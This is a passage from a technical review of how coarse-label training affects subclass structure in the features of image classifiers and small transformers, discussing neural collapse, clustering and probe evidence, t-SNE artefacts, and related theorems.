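The classifier got more than 93% of the test pictures right. If the subclasses had merged completely, it could have got at most 50% right. A linear probe trained on the true fine labels did about as well, and so did a ResNet-18 trained on all ten categories from the start. The heatmaps and plots describe the training set, but the test score shows that the finding also holds for new pictures.

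The procedure involves some supervision, because Yang and colleagues chose the number of clusters. K-means returns two clusters from any data when set to find two, so the result doesn't show that the features contain exactly two groups per superclass. The distance matrices don't provide unsupervised evidence for that number either, because computing them requires the fine labels. The test does show that the best two-way split of the drawing falls close to the boundary between the original categories.

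Choosing the best matching uses the test labels, but this can add only a little to the score. If the clusters had nothing to do with the subclasses, either of the two possible matchings within a superclass would get about half its 2,000 test pictures right, give or take 1.1 percentage points. Taking the better of the two would raise the expected score to about 51%. In practice, a few labelled pictures per cluster would be enough to match the clusters to subclasses.

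The use of t-SNE deserves more suspicion. Yang and colleagues also used it to draw each superclass, and the drawings show the two original categories as well-separated islands. But t-SNE can produce such islands from data that is hardly separated at all. It begins by converting distances into neighbour probabilities,

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\|h_i-h_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)},$$

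where $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood around point $i$. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The drawing stays the same even if $C$ is so large that all the points are almost equally far apart. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this to prove that a perfectly clustered drawing can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. There is an older guarantee in the other direction: Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that t-SNE recovers clusters that really are well separated. That doesn't help someone who has only the drawing.

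So we can learn almost nothing from the islands about the size of the gap between airplanes and dogs. But the islands can't be entirely an artefact. t-SNE didn't have the fine labels, so it could separate airplanes from dogs only if the distances between features already reflected that difference. The constructed datasets of Bergam and colleagues keep the order of all the distances and change only their sizes. The final classifier also works on the original features, where t-SNE can't exaggerate the gap.

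The same property may have helped the test, because independent noise in hundreds of directions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and that amount cancels out in t-SNE. K-means might do worse if applied directly to the 512 features, so the 93% is better evidence that the subclasses are linearly separable than that they form clusters.

### The merges were an easy case

One objection to the design is that it puts very different subclasses, such as airplanes and dogs, under the same coarse label. Yang and colleagues repeated the distance measurements with randomly chosen pairs and found the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on how the classes were numbered. This doesn't answer the objection, though, because most random pairs are also dissimilar. DenseNet-121, another common architecture, also kept the subclasses apart, but VGG-18 did not.

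A network trained to recognise "airplane or dog" presumably has to recognise airplanes and dogs separately, since no visual feature unites them and excludes frogs and ships. Members of a natural superclass can share such a feature, so a network may not need to tell them apart. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, analyse a small network on idealised data in which each superclass has one feature common to all its members, and each subclass has an additional feature of its own. They prove that coarse training teaches the network only the common features well. It then fails on hard examples that lack the common feature, whereas a network trained on fine labels can still classify these by their subclass features.

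Their data has the shortcut that the merged CIFAR-10 lacks. The 93% therefore shows that a coarse label doesn't by itself erase a subclass difference, but it probably overstates how much of the difference survives inside an ordinary category. Yang and colleagues found that some similar subclasses mixed within the natural superclasses of CIFAR-100.

### Why a small network can keep the clusters apart

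Yang and colleagues also prove that subclasses stay apart in a much simpler setting. The data are $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, split equally among four clusters. Each point is $x_i=\mu+\xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the mean of its cluster and $\xi_i$ is random noise with variance $\kappa^2$ in every direction. The four means are perpendicular to each other, and each has length $\tau$. Clusters 1 and 2 share the label $+1$, and clusters 3 and 4 share the label $-1$.

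The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron has a weight vector $w$ and outputs $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z)=z^3/3$ for inputs between $-1$ and $1$ and continues as a straight line beyond. The head simply adds up the neurons' outputs and doesn't change during training. The loss for a point with label $y$ and output $f$ is $-yf/2$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes a neuron's weights by

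$$\Delta w=\frac{\eta}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)^2\,x_i.$$

The proof follows two quantities for each neuron: its alignment with the mean of a cluster, $\zeta=w\cdot\mu$, and its alignment with the noise of a single point, $\phi_k=w\cdot\xi_k$. For clusters 1 and 2, leaving out small cross terms,

$$\Delta\zeta\approx\frac{\eta\tau^2}{8}\,\zeta^2,\qquad \Delta\phi_k\approx\frac{\eta\kappa^2d}{2n}\,(\zeta+\phi_k)^2.$$

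All $n/4$ points of a cluster push the neuron along their shared mean, but only point $k$ pushes it along the noise of point $k$. While $\phi_k$ is small, alignment with the mean changes faster than alignment with that noise by a factor of about $n\tau^2/(4\kappa^2d)$. This factor is large because the theorem also assumes that the means are much longer than the typical noise vector, whose length is about $\kappa\sqrt d$. Two points from the same cluster differ only in their noise, so they produce nearly the same hidden activations.

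That explains why each cluster stays tight, but not why clusters 1 and 2 stay apart, since both push in the direction of the same label. The answer lies in the random starting weights. A neuron's initial alignment with each of the two means is positive or negative with equal probability. A positive alignment grows, while a negative one shrinks towards zero without changing sign during the period that the theorem covers. About a quarter of the neurons start out positive on cluster 1 and negative on cluster 2, and these continue to give the two clusters outputs of opposite sign. For points $x_1$ and $x_2$ from cluster 1 and $x_3$ from cluster 2, the result is that

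$$\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|\ll\|h(x_1)-h(x_3)\|.$$

The clusters were already far apart in the input, so the theorem is best read as showing that training preserves this separation.

The result is proved only for a bounded number of steps, proportional to $1/(\eta\omega\tau^3)$, where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. Under its growth equation, $\zeta$ would reach infinity in finite time, but the proof stops while every neuron's input is still between $-1$ and $1$. The loss $-yf/2$ can decrease without limit, so training has no optimum to approach. This loss approximates the usual logistic loss only while the outputs are small, early in training, whereas neural collapse concerns the end of training.

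Both theories could be right about the same kind of network. Hong and Ling find that when the input dimension $d$ exceeds the number of training examples $n$, the best solution for a two-layer network is very likely a collapsed one. Yang and colleagues' theorem requires $n$ to be far below the cube root of $d$, which is well inside that range. The two analyses use different losses and activations, but together they suggest that a network could keep subclasses separate for a long period of training before reaching a collapsed optimum.

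The theorem does not directly explain the CIFAR-10 result, because CIFAR-10 does not meet the same requirement. Its training set has 50,000 pictures, while the cube root of $d$ is less than 15.

The result may also depend on the cubic activation. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) study nearly the same data with the standard ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Its slope is the same for every positive input, so all the subclasses that a neuron responds to influence it equally during training, and it tends to align with their average direction. A neuron pointing in that direction responds identically to the centre of every subclass in the class. With a suitably normalised third power of the ReLU, subclasses that produce stronger responses have more influence, and neurons tend to specialise in single subclasses.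 Min and Vidal prove parts of this account and support the rest with experiments. ResNet-18 uses ordinary ReLUs and still separated airplanes from dogs, so results for a single hidden layer don't carry over to it directly.

Yang and colleagues also ran simulations that fall between the theorem and the real network. They drew points from eight Gaussian clusters, merged the clusters in pairs, and trained a two-layer network for 1,000 steps. They measured subclass structure as the mean squared distance between merged clusters divided by the mean squared distance within one cluster. This ratio was higher with more input dimensions and more hidden neurons. It also depended on how different the merged clusters were, as the objection about easy merges would suggest. Weight decay had no effect in the simulations, but on CIFAR-10 some settings of learning rate and weight decay left stronger subclass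 structure than others.

### Extensions since 2023

No one seems to have directly replicated the merged CIFAR-10 experiment. More recent studies have instead looked at what networks learn from coarse labels on a larger scale, or at within-class variation in other kinds of model.

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks from scratch on ImageNet with between 2 and 64 labels. To make the labels, they took the features of a trained network, found the directions of greatest variation, and split the pictures at the median along each one. Three splits give eight labels, each covering well over a hundred thousand varied pictures. They compared the distances between objects in the new networks with human similarity judgements from about 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd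 one out of three pictures.

Networks trained on as few as eight labels matched these judgements better than the same architecture trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories, and better than much larger models such as CLIP and DINOv3. The kind of coarse label matters, though. On a related test against recordings of brain activity, networks trained on labels based on raw pixel values did worse than an untrained network.

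This makes it hard to argue that coarse labels generally produce poor features, but it is only indirect evidence about subclasses. Agreement over all pairs of objects can come largely from broad distinctions, such as animals versus tools, that the labels may teach. Mehta and Bonner also used the layer that matched best on separate data, which may not be the layer where collapse is strongest, and they didn't test whether their networks had collapsed.

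*BioCLIP 2* (2025) bears more directly on residual variation and describes a model trained to match pictures of organisms with their biological names. After extensive training, differences within a species remained in directions perpendicular to those that separate species, where NC1 would not detect them. However, the usual theory of collapse assumes fewer classes than feature dimensions, and this model has far more species than its 768 dimensions, so the result does not show subclasses surviving where the theory says they should vanish.

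*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) argues that the leftover variation in language models stores information and is not a sign of unfinished collapse. Across 14 models, broad categories accounted for only 4–12% of the variance in the representations, while differences between contexts of the same token (a word or piece of a word) accounted for 79–91%. Predicting what comes next requires context, so training a language model, unlike training on coarse labels, rewards keeping those differences.

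## Which subclasses stay apart and which merge?

When a superclass contains subclasses that look alike, a coarse-trained network tends to mix some of them. Airplanes and dogs, which look nothing alike, stayed apart in the merged CIFAR-10. The most direct evidence of mixing comes from two studies that trained networks on natural superclasses and on mixed superclasses made from the same pictures.

### Bicycles, motorcycles and buses

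Yang and colleagues made the comparison with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped by kind into 20 official superclasses of five, such as "aquatic mammals", which includes beavers and dolphins. They trained one ResNet-18 on the official superclasses and another on 20 random ones, then used t-SNE to plot the features of individual superclasses.

A single superclass can contain both subclasses that merge and subclasses that don't. In the official superclass "vehicles 1", bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the "non-insect invertebrates", crabs mixed with lobsters, while snails, spiders and worms were easier to tell apart. The subclasses that merged are the ones people would also find most alike. Subclasses formed much clearer groups in the random superclasses.

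These results are only t-SNE plots, which can hide a small gap among larger variation or exaggerate one. The plots show that crabs and lobsters don't form clusters of their own, but the network may still distinguish them.

Yang and colleagues also varied similarity directly in their simulations with Gaussian clusters. They merged clusters in pairs as before, but in half of the superclasses they placed the two cluster centres close together. The noise around each centre had variance 1 in every direction. The centres of dissimilar clusters had variance $\sigma^2=4$, and the centres of similar clusters had variance $\tau^2$ around a shared point. For the raw inputs, the ratio of the mean squared distance between merged clusters to that within a cluster is about

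$$\frac{2d+2d\sigma^2}{2d}=1+\sigma^2=5$$

for dissimilar clusters, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $1+\tau^2$ for similar ones. In the trained network, a superclass had a clear internal structure only if its clusters were different enough to begin with. As with the heatmaps, though, a ratio close to 1 doesn't rule out that a linear probe could separate the clusters.

### Why a shared feature matters

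Nguyen and Kornblith also attribute the difference to shared features. All birds have beaks and feathers, so a network can learn those and ignore what separates one kind of bird from another. It can't do this for the class "airplane or dog".

The idealised data of Hong and colleagues show why training favours a feature common to all the subclasses of a superclass. In an ordinary picture, the common feature and the subclass feature are equally strong. But the common feature appears in every ordinary picture of the superclass, while each subclass feature appears only in those of its own subclass. With five equally large subclasses, early training therefore pushes a neuron roughly five times as hard towards the common feature as towards any one subclass feature. Once the common feature is enough to predict the labels, the loss is small, so training does little to teach the network the subclass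 features. Fine labels remove this imbalance because each subclass feature then appears in every ordinary picture with its label.

*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* explains the same idea in terms of the boundaries a network has to draw. A network doesn't need a boundary between cats and dogs to separate animals from vehicles, but it does need one to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars. The paper uses "boundary redundancy" for the extent to which the boundaries between subclasses are unnecessary for the coarse task. Redundancy is high for animals and vehicles and low for the mixed groups.

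If this is right, training on fine labels should help most with the coarse task when redundancy is low, since the network needs the subclass boundaries anyway. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10 categories, fine labels consistently improved coarse accuracy for the mixed grouping but never for the grouping into animals and vehicles. A more exact test used synthetic points on eight concentric circles that alternate between two coarse labels, each with four subclasses. Redundancy is zero when each circle is its own subclass and 0.75 when each circle contains equal shares of four subclasses. Fine labels helped less as redundancy increased.

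These experiments measured accuracy on the coarse task, not the features. They support the claim that a mixed superclass forces a network to distinguish its subclasses somewhere, but not necessarily in the last hidden layer. A network could recognise airplanes and dogs separately in an earlier layer and then add the two signals together, so that its last hidden layer represented only "airplane or dog". The explanation is therefore incomplete, and whether a network merges the signals before the output layer may depend on its architecture.

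Recent theory covers the opposite extreme, in which everything with the same label is similar. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses orthogonally separable data, where inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels do not. In this analysis, which unlike the unconstrained features model includes the inputs, the features of each class collapse onto a single direction, although their lengths may vary. Subclasses could then differ only in the length of their features, and rescaling all features to the same length would remove that difference. In the theorem of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, the subclass means are perpendicular and the subclasses stay apart. The two results also use different losses and activations, but the shared-feature explanation would predict these outcomes from the difference in data.

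The subclasses in a superclass can also be very different and still share a simple feature. The pixel-based labels that Mehta and Bonner tested reflected properties such as brightness and contrast. Bright pictures presumably include both airplanes and dogs, but a network can detect brightness without recognising either. This may be why networks trained on these labels matched brain recordings poorly. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that variety within a superclass keeps its subclasses apart only when they don't all share a simple feature.

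### Natural and shuffled hierarchies

Nguyen and Kornblith carried out the most systematic study of this question. They used BREEDS, a set of benchmarks built from ImageNet and a revised version of WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. WordNet puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", whereas BREEDS groups things only if they also share some visual information. The study used three datasets:

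- living-17, with superclasses such as bear, parrot and butterfly;
- nonliving-26, with superclasses such as boat, chair and hat;
- entity-13, with broader superclasses such as mammal, furniture and garment.

Each superclass contained four ImageNet categories, with about 1,300 training pictures per category. After training networks on the superclasses, Nguyen and Kornblith scaled the activations for each held-out picture to length 1 and grouped them into between 4 and 40 clusters within each superclass. They allowed more than four clusters because a category may contain finer groups. They then made a mixed version of entity-13 by randomly distributing the same 52 categories among the 13 superclasses.

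With the natural superclasses, AMI was low but above zero throughout the network. Shuffling raised it substantially in both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older architecture with a plain sequence of layers. The increase tended to be largest near the end of the network. Shuffling living-17 gave the same result.

Nguyen and Kornblith plot the AMI scores as curves, but they give exact purity figures for a preliminary test on the natural superclasses. That test used unscaled activations from the last hidden layer of VGG-16.

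| Clustering method | entity-13 | living-17 | nonliving-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| Ward's method | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.377 |

Four random clusters of 50 pictures would have an average purity of about 0.31, so the clusters were only slightly better than random. The random average is above 0.25, even though the four subclasses are equally common, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per category, and in a sample that small some subclass will be overrepresented in every cluster. These figures probably understate VGG-16's best result, since scaling the activations would have helped and an earlier layer does better.

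The shuffling experiment and the CIFAR-100 comparison share a weakness. Shuffling changes the clustering problem as well as the training labels. A group made up of a bird, a chair, a truck and a vegetable is easier to divide than a group of four birds, whatever labels the network trained on. Part of the rise in AMI would occur even if training had no effect on the subclasses. The larger increase near the output suggests that training also contributes, but deeper layers might separate dissimilar objects better anyway. Clustering the same natural and shuffled groups in a network trained without labels would show how much of the increase comes from the groups themselves.

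Another of Nguyen and Kornblith's experiments avoids this problem by keeping the clustering task fixed and changing only the training labels. They trained ResNet-50s on superclasses or on subclasses, then clustered pictures from four other datasets: flowers, aerial views of land use, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 196 models of car. Subclass labels usually improved purity only a little, but the improvement was large for the cats and dogs, many of which belonged to breeds that were also subclasses in the training data. This is good evidence that a network trained on the label "dog" separates breeds less clearly than one trained on breed labels, even though both were trained on the same pictures of dogs.

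### Different runs find different clusters

Nguyen and Kornblith also trained VGG-16 three times from different random starting weights. The runs had almost the same AMI at each layer but could still have found different clusters, so they compared the clusterings using the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of pictures belongs in the same cluster. After a correction for chance, identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

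For the natural superclasses, the agreement was low in most layers. In VGG-16 it was highest in the first convolutional layer, well before the layers where subclasses are easiest to find. In ResNet-50 it was relatively high near both the start and the end. With shuffled superclasses, the agreement rose in the last layers, where AMI was also high.

The shuffled result is unsurprising, because clusterings that all match the subclasses must also match one another. In the natural result, the clusters differ between runs, which suggests that the features of a natural superclass have no strong grouping, or at least none that Ward's method can find reliably. If the networks had divided birds in some other consistent way, such as by pose or background, the AMI with the subclasses could still have been low, but different runs should have produced similar clusters. Anyone who clusters the features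 of a single network could therefore mistake an accident of that training run for a real subclass.

### Architecture makes a difference, but it is unclear why

The layer where subclasses were easiest to find differed between networks. In ResNet-50, AMI tended to rise with depth and peaked at the end. In VGG-16, it peaked at the first of the three fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones. ViT-B, a vision transformer, had a lower peak AMI than ResNet-50 on both versions of entity-13, and lower than VGG-16 on the shuffled version.

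Nguyen and Kornblith describe the transformers as less clusterable than ResNets with similar performance, but their accuracy figures on the superclasses don't support the comparison.

| Network | Accuracy on entity-13 (%) | Accuracy on shuffled entity-13 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 88.3 |
| VGG-16 | 86.3 | 76.5 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 86.6 | 78.1 |
| VGG-16 with layer normalization | 77.2 | 73.6 |
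| ViT-B | 81.3 | 72.6 |

The transformer was 11 points behind ResNet-50 on the natural superclasses and almost 16 behind on the shuffled ones. Hong and colleagues point out that vision transformers usually need very large training sets. Entity-13 has fewer than 70,000 training images, so the clusterability may be low because the network hadn't learned the images very well, rather than because of anything specific to transformers.

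The table also shows that every network did worse on the shuffled task. This fits the idea that mixed superclasses require more learning, since the network can't rely on a shared feature.

ResNet-50 differs from the original VGG-16 partly in using normalization. Batch normalization rescales each activation using its mean and variance over a batch of pictures, while layer normalization uses the activations for a single picture. When Nguyen and Kornblith added either kind to VGG-16, AMI rose in the intermediate layers, and batch normalization had the larger effect. But batch normalization moved the peak AMI to an earlier layer without raising it, and they know of no explanation for this.

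VGG is also the exception in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 kept the merged CIFAR-10 categories apart, but in VGG-18 the distances between merged categories were nearly the same as those within a category. This was already true early in training, so long training can't have been the cause. Yang and colleagues leave the reason open.

This seems to conflict with Nguyen and Kornblith's finding that shuffling made subclasses much easier to find in VGG-16. One possible explanation is that Yang and colleagues looked only at the last hidden layer, while VGG-16 separated subclasses best in an earlier one. Another is that they report only average distances for VGG-18, not the results of their clustering and probe test. Average distances can be almost equal even when a linear probe could separate the subclasses, so the subclasses may have merged less than the distances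 suggest.

The networks also differ in whether they have shortcuts, which carry activations past intermediate layers. ResNet and DenseNet have them, so a difference between airplanes and dogs that exists halfway through the network could reach the features more easily. VGG has none and could merge the two signals permanently. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it by removing shortcuts from a ResNet or adding them to a VGG. Vision transformers also have shortcuts and still scored low, so shortcuts can't be enough by themselves.

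Network depth may also affect whether subclasses stay apart. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) trained networks of different depths on a toy problem in which one of two classes contained two clusters. Only sufficiently deep networks appeared to distinguish the clusters.

### Probes and clustering favour different training methods

Nguyen and Kornblith also compared cross-entropy with squared error. The two losses gave similar AMI in most layers of ResNet-50, but AMI fell in the last few layers with squared error, steeply on shuffled entity-13. They suspect that squared error makes the final layers fit the training labels too closely. If so, even the dissimilar subclasses of a mixed superclass become harder to find when the loss puts enough emphasis on the labels.

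They then tested networks that other researchers had trained on all of ImageNet with nine different losses and forms of regularisation. On new datasets, squared error again produced the worst clusters. Earlier work had found that plain cross-entropy was best for linear classifiers on new tasks, but label smoothing and dropout produced better clusters. Label smoothing replaces the targets of 0 and 1 with less extreme values, and dropout switches off random activations during training.

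The best network, like the best layer, therefore depends on how someone plans to recover the subclasses. Someone with fine labels for some pictures should choose by the probe results, while someone without any has to rely on clustering.

### Ordinary categories are harder than "airplane or dog"

Yang and colleagues reached 93% on the merged CIFAR-10, which is roughly 86% of the way from chance to a perfect score. The purity of about 0.37 for natural superclasses in VGG-16 is less than 10% of the way. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different networks and clustering procedures. But most concepts people use group similar things together, and for such concepts the 93% is much too optimistic.

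Natural subclasses do not always merge, though. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, trained Wide ResNets on the official superclasses of CIFAR-100 with 192 combinations of settings, including learning rate, weight decay, depth and width. For each subclass $C$, they looked for neurons anywhere in the network that responded more strongly to it than to the rest of its superclass $R$, using the score

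$$\frac{\mu_C-\mu_R}{\sigma_C+\sigma_R},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's response before its activation function. They averaged the score over the 30 most selective neurons for each subclass and took the median over all subclasses.

Most of the networks fitted their training labels almost perfectly, but some distinguished the subclasses better than others. Those networks also tended to be more accurate on new pictures. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.71 across the settings. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones. Using only the most selective neuron for each subclass gave 0.69.

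Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer think that distinguishing subclasses helps a network generalise. The correlation doesn't prove this, because a setting such as data augmentation could improve both independently. It does show that training accuracy on the coarse labels doesn't reliably indicate whether natural subclasses have merged. But the selective neurons could be in any layer, so some networks may have distinguished the subclasses in earlier layers without keeping them apart in their final features.

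Dogs and birds, as subclasses of "animal", are probably less alike than crabs and lobsters but more alike than airplanes and dogs. They share features that distinguish them from vehicles, but they look more different from each other than a bicycle does from a motorcycle. The CIFAR-100 drawings suggest that a network trained with the label "animal" could separate dogs from birds but still mix similar dog breeds.

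Mehta and Bonner's networks are consistent with this. After training on eight labels, they clearly separated animals, food and vehicles, although these were not their training labels. Mehta and Bonner don't claim that such networks can also recognise fine categories. They expect this to need further learning, perhaps with coarse labels first and finer ones added later.

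## When in training, and in which layers, is subclass structure strongest?

Subclasses that have merged in the last layer of a network trained on coarse labels may have been easy to separate earlier in training, or may still be separate a few layers earlier. Several studies report that features first reflect similarities between the inputs and later mainly reflect the labels. In Yang and colleagues' heatmaps, for example, features within each original category became similar before features across the merged pairs did. It is less clear whether training on coarse labels eventually erases the subclasses.

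### Subclass information can rise and then fall

The most direct evidence of erasure over time comes from Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell the even-numbered CIFAR-10 categories from the odd-numbered ones, which gives two superclasses of five subclasses each. Throughout training they measured how much "usable information" the features $Z$ contained about a label $Y$,

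$$I_u(Z;Y)=H(Y)-L_{CE},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $L_{CE}$ is the test loss of a small neural network that learns to read the label from the features. Ten equally common categories have an uncertainty of 3.32 bits. The coarse label accounts for 1 bit of this, so at most 2.32 bits concern the subclasses.

Information about the coarse label rose towards 1 bit, as expected. Information about the ten categories also rose early in training, even though the network never saw their labels, then fell around epoch 100.

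This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who used the same architecture and images and still found subclass structure after 1,000 epochs. The superclasses could explain the difference. The superclass of odd-numbered categories contains both cats and dogs, and both automobiles and trucks, whereas Yang and colleagues mostly paired categories that look nothing alike. The measures also differ, because usable information depends on the decoder's loss, not its accuracy, and so can fall when the decoder makes the same number of mistakes with more confidence. Applying both measures to both sets of superclasses would show which difference matters.

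Kleinman and colleagues found a more complete loss of subclass information in a toy task. The network receives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target. It must answer "left" or "right" to indicate which target matches the checkerboard's dominant colour. The answer "left" covers both red and green checkerboards, so colour is a subclass of direction. After training, colour information in a small five-layer network decreased with depth, and the last layer contained about 1 bit of usable information about direction and almost none about colour.

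The network has to use colour to work out the direction, so it represents colour partway through, then drops it before the output. A network trained on "airplane or dog" might do the same with subclasses. How much colour information the network drops depends on its starting point. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained the network to name the colour, some colour information remained after it had learned to give the direction.

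### Three synthetic languages

A language model learns to predict the next word. Long contexts almost never recur, so most contexts in its training data have only one correct next word. If these next words are equally common, neural collapse theory predicts that the model's representations of contexts with different next words end up equally far apart, however similar the contexts are. Yet language models clearly represent such similarities. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026, *Structure Before Collapse*) investigated this by training small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on three artificial languages in which they knew exactly which contexts were alike.

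In the first language, each example has a unique ID number, a specific colour and a specific shape, and its label gives the broad colour and shape. For instance, "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". Two colours and four shapes make eight labels for the 800 examples. The labels don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue square.

Zhao and colleagues took the inner product of the features for every pair of examples, $G_{ij}=h_i\cdot h_j$, and compared the resulting matrix with two idealised ones:

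- The semantic matrix counts shared attributes. Its entry is 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue square.
- The label-driven matrix contains 1 for two examples with the same label and 0 for all other pairs, which is the pattern that neural collapse predicts, up to scale and a constant.

In the largest model, with eight layers and 64 features, $G$ resembled the semantic matrix at epoch 30 and had moved towards the label-driven matrix by epoch 10,000. In some models, the correlation with the semantic matrix was close to 1 early in training, then declined as the correlation with the label-driven matrix increased.

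These correlations can be misleading because the two idealised matrices are similar. With eight equally common labels, the correlation between them is 5/7 (about 0.71), so even a fully collapsed network would get that score on the semantic comparison. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels. Semantic similarity still rose early and declined later, so the early structure does not come only from examples with the same label becoming more similar.

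The second language has simple sentences in which the kind of subject and the kind of verb together determine the kind of object. There are ten kinds of subject and ten kinds of verb, some much more common than others. Semantic structure was again clear at epoch 30 and weaker by epoch 10,000, but some similarities between labels remained. Zhao and colleagues think they probably remained because of the unequal frequencies.

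The third language has nested phrases, and a word's position in the nesting determines whether that word fixes the next word's category. Semantic structure peaked later in this language. It was clear at epoch 200 and still faintly visible at epoch 10,000.

Wider models generally matched the semantic matrix better at their peak, then moved further towards the label-driven matrix. The early phase therefore doesn't result from having too few features to keep all the labels equally far apart. In the third language, models with only 8 or 16 features kept more of the semantic structure until the end of training.

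### A model with both phases

Zhao and colleagues reproduce the two phases in a much simpler model, the spherical bag-of-words model. An example becomes a vector $x$ with a 1 for every token it contains and a 0 for every other token. The model multiplies this vector by a matrix $H$ and scales the result to length 1,

$$h(x)=\frac{Hx}{\|Hx\|},$$

and a linear head turns $h(x)$ into scores. For their two theorems, Zhao and colleagues fix the head so that the weight vectors $w_c$ of the labels are equally spaced, and train only $H$.

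Their first theorem describes a single step of gradient descent. It assumes that the initial scores are nearly equal, that the unscaled features $z_i=Hx_i$ have nearly equal lengths, and that the features are hardly aligned with the correct labels' weights. Under these conditions,

$$\Delta z_i\approx\alpha\eta\sum_j (x_i\cdot x_j)\,w_{y_j},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $1/\alpha$ is the typical initial length, and $x_i\cdot x_j$ is the number of tokens that examples $i$ and $j$ share. Each example therefore moves towards the labels of all the examples it shares tokens with, because changing the weights for "red" changes the features of everything red. The unconstrained features model has no shared weights, so it can't produce this effect.

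In the colour and shape language, suppose there is one token per colour and per shape, and many examples per label. A red circle shares two tokens with other red circles and one token with each example of the four labels that match it in colour or shape. Working through the sum gives the following cosines between the first changes:

| Pair of examples | Cosine after the first step | Cosine under neural collapse |
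|---|---|---|
| Red circle and red square | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Red circle and blue circle | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Red circle and blue square | −0.71 | −0.14 |

The second theorem is about the end of training. If gradient descent reaches a global minimum, the scaled features of every example point exactly along the weight vector of its label, and all similarities between different labels disappear. This is possible because every example has its own ID token, so $H$ can give it any features.

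Without scaling to length 1, the model keeps its semantic structure even at convergence. Zhao and colleagues compare this scaling to the layer normalization at the end of a transformer. The theorems cover only the first step and the optimum, and the second theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum, but simulations with both a fixed and a trainable head show the structure's full rise and decline.

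### How far the result applies to subclasses

Zhao and colleagues argue that their findings help explain why Yang and colleagues found fine structure, since it appears early and would eventually collapse. But the two studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues measured whether examples with different labels, such as "red circle" and "red square", are more similar when they share an attribute, whereas subclasses have the same label. Similarity between labels disappears when the class means become equally spaced (NC2), while subclass differences disappear only when the examples within a label no longer vary (NC1).

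The first theorem doesn't imply an early phase with distinct subclasses either. Suppose the label gives only the colour, so that circles and squares are subclasses of "red". A red circle then shares five tokens with red examples for every one it shares with blue examples, and so does a red square. The formula gives both the same first change, so this step doesn't separate them. It would separate subclasses only if they differed in what they shared with other superclasses. In the merged CIFAR-10, for example, dogs and airplanes are in the same superclass, but dogs look more like cats, which are in another.

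The first language contains real subclasses, because "dark red" and "light red" share a label, but neither idealised matrix distinguishes them. NC1, which measures the variation within labels relative to the distance between them, fell sharply during training in all three languages. A linear probe might still tell the subclasses apart, as the earlier two-axis example showed.

Besides the kind of structure, several differences could reconcile the decline in the synthetic languages with the persistence in CIFAR-10.

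| | First synthetic language | Merged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure measured | Similarity between labels | Differences within a label |
| Training data | 800 short strings, each with a unique ID | 50,000 photographs |
| Number of features | 4 to 64 | 512 |
| Longest training | 10,000 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
| Normalization just before the head | Yes | No |

The number of features is an unlikely explanation. Wider models collapsed more completely in the synthetic languages, and the ResNet-18 had far more features than it needed for five labels.

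Training time is harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues used all 800 examples in every update, so 10,000 epochs were 10,000 updates. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 epochs would take about 390,000 updates with batches of 128 pictures, a common size. So the CIFAR-10 network was not necessarily at an earlier stage of training, although it may have needed many more updates to collapse.

Normalization and the data seem more promising explanations. In the bag-of-words model, removing normalization is enough to preserve semantic structure indefinitely. The unique IDs also let a network adjust each example's features separately, which is much harder with photographs that share edges, textures and shapes. Neither study varied these factors in a coarse-trained image classifier, so their importance for subclasses is still a guess.

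### Collapse can lag behind fitting

A network can fit its labels long before its features collapse. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, prove this kind of delay for a class of networks with squared-error loss, a smooth activation function and particular starting weights. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the numbers of steps that guarantee a small loss and a small within-class variance are of order

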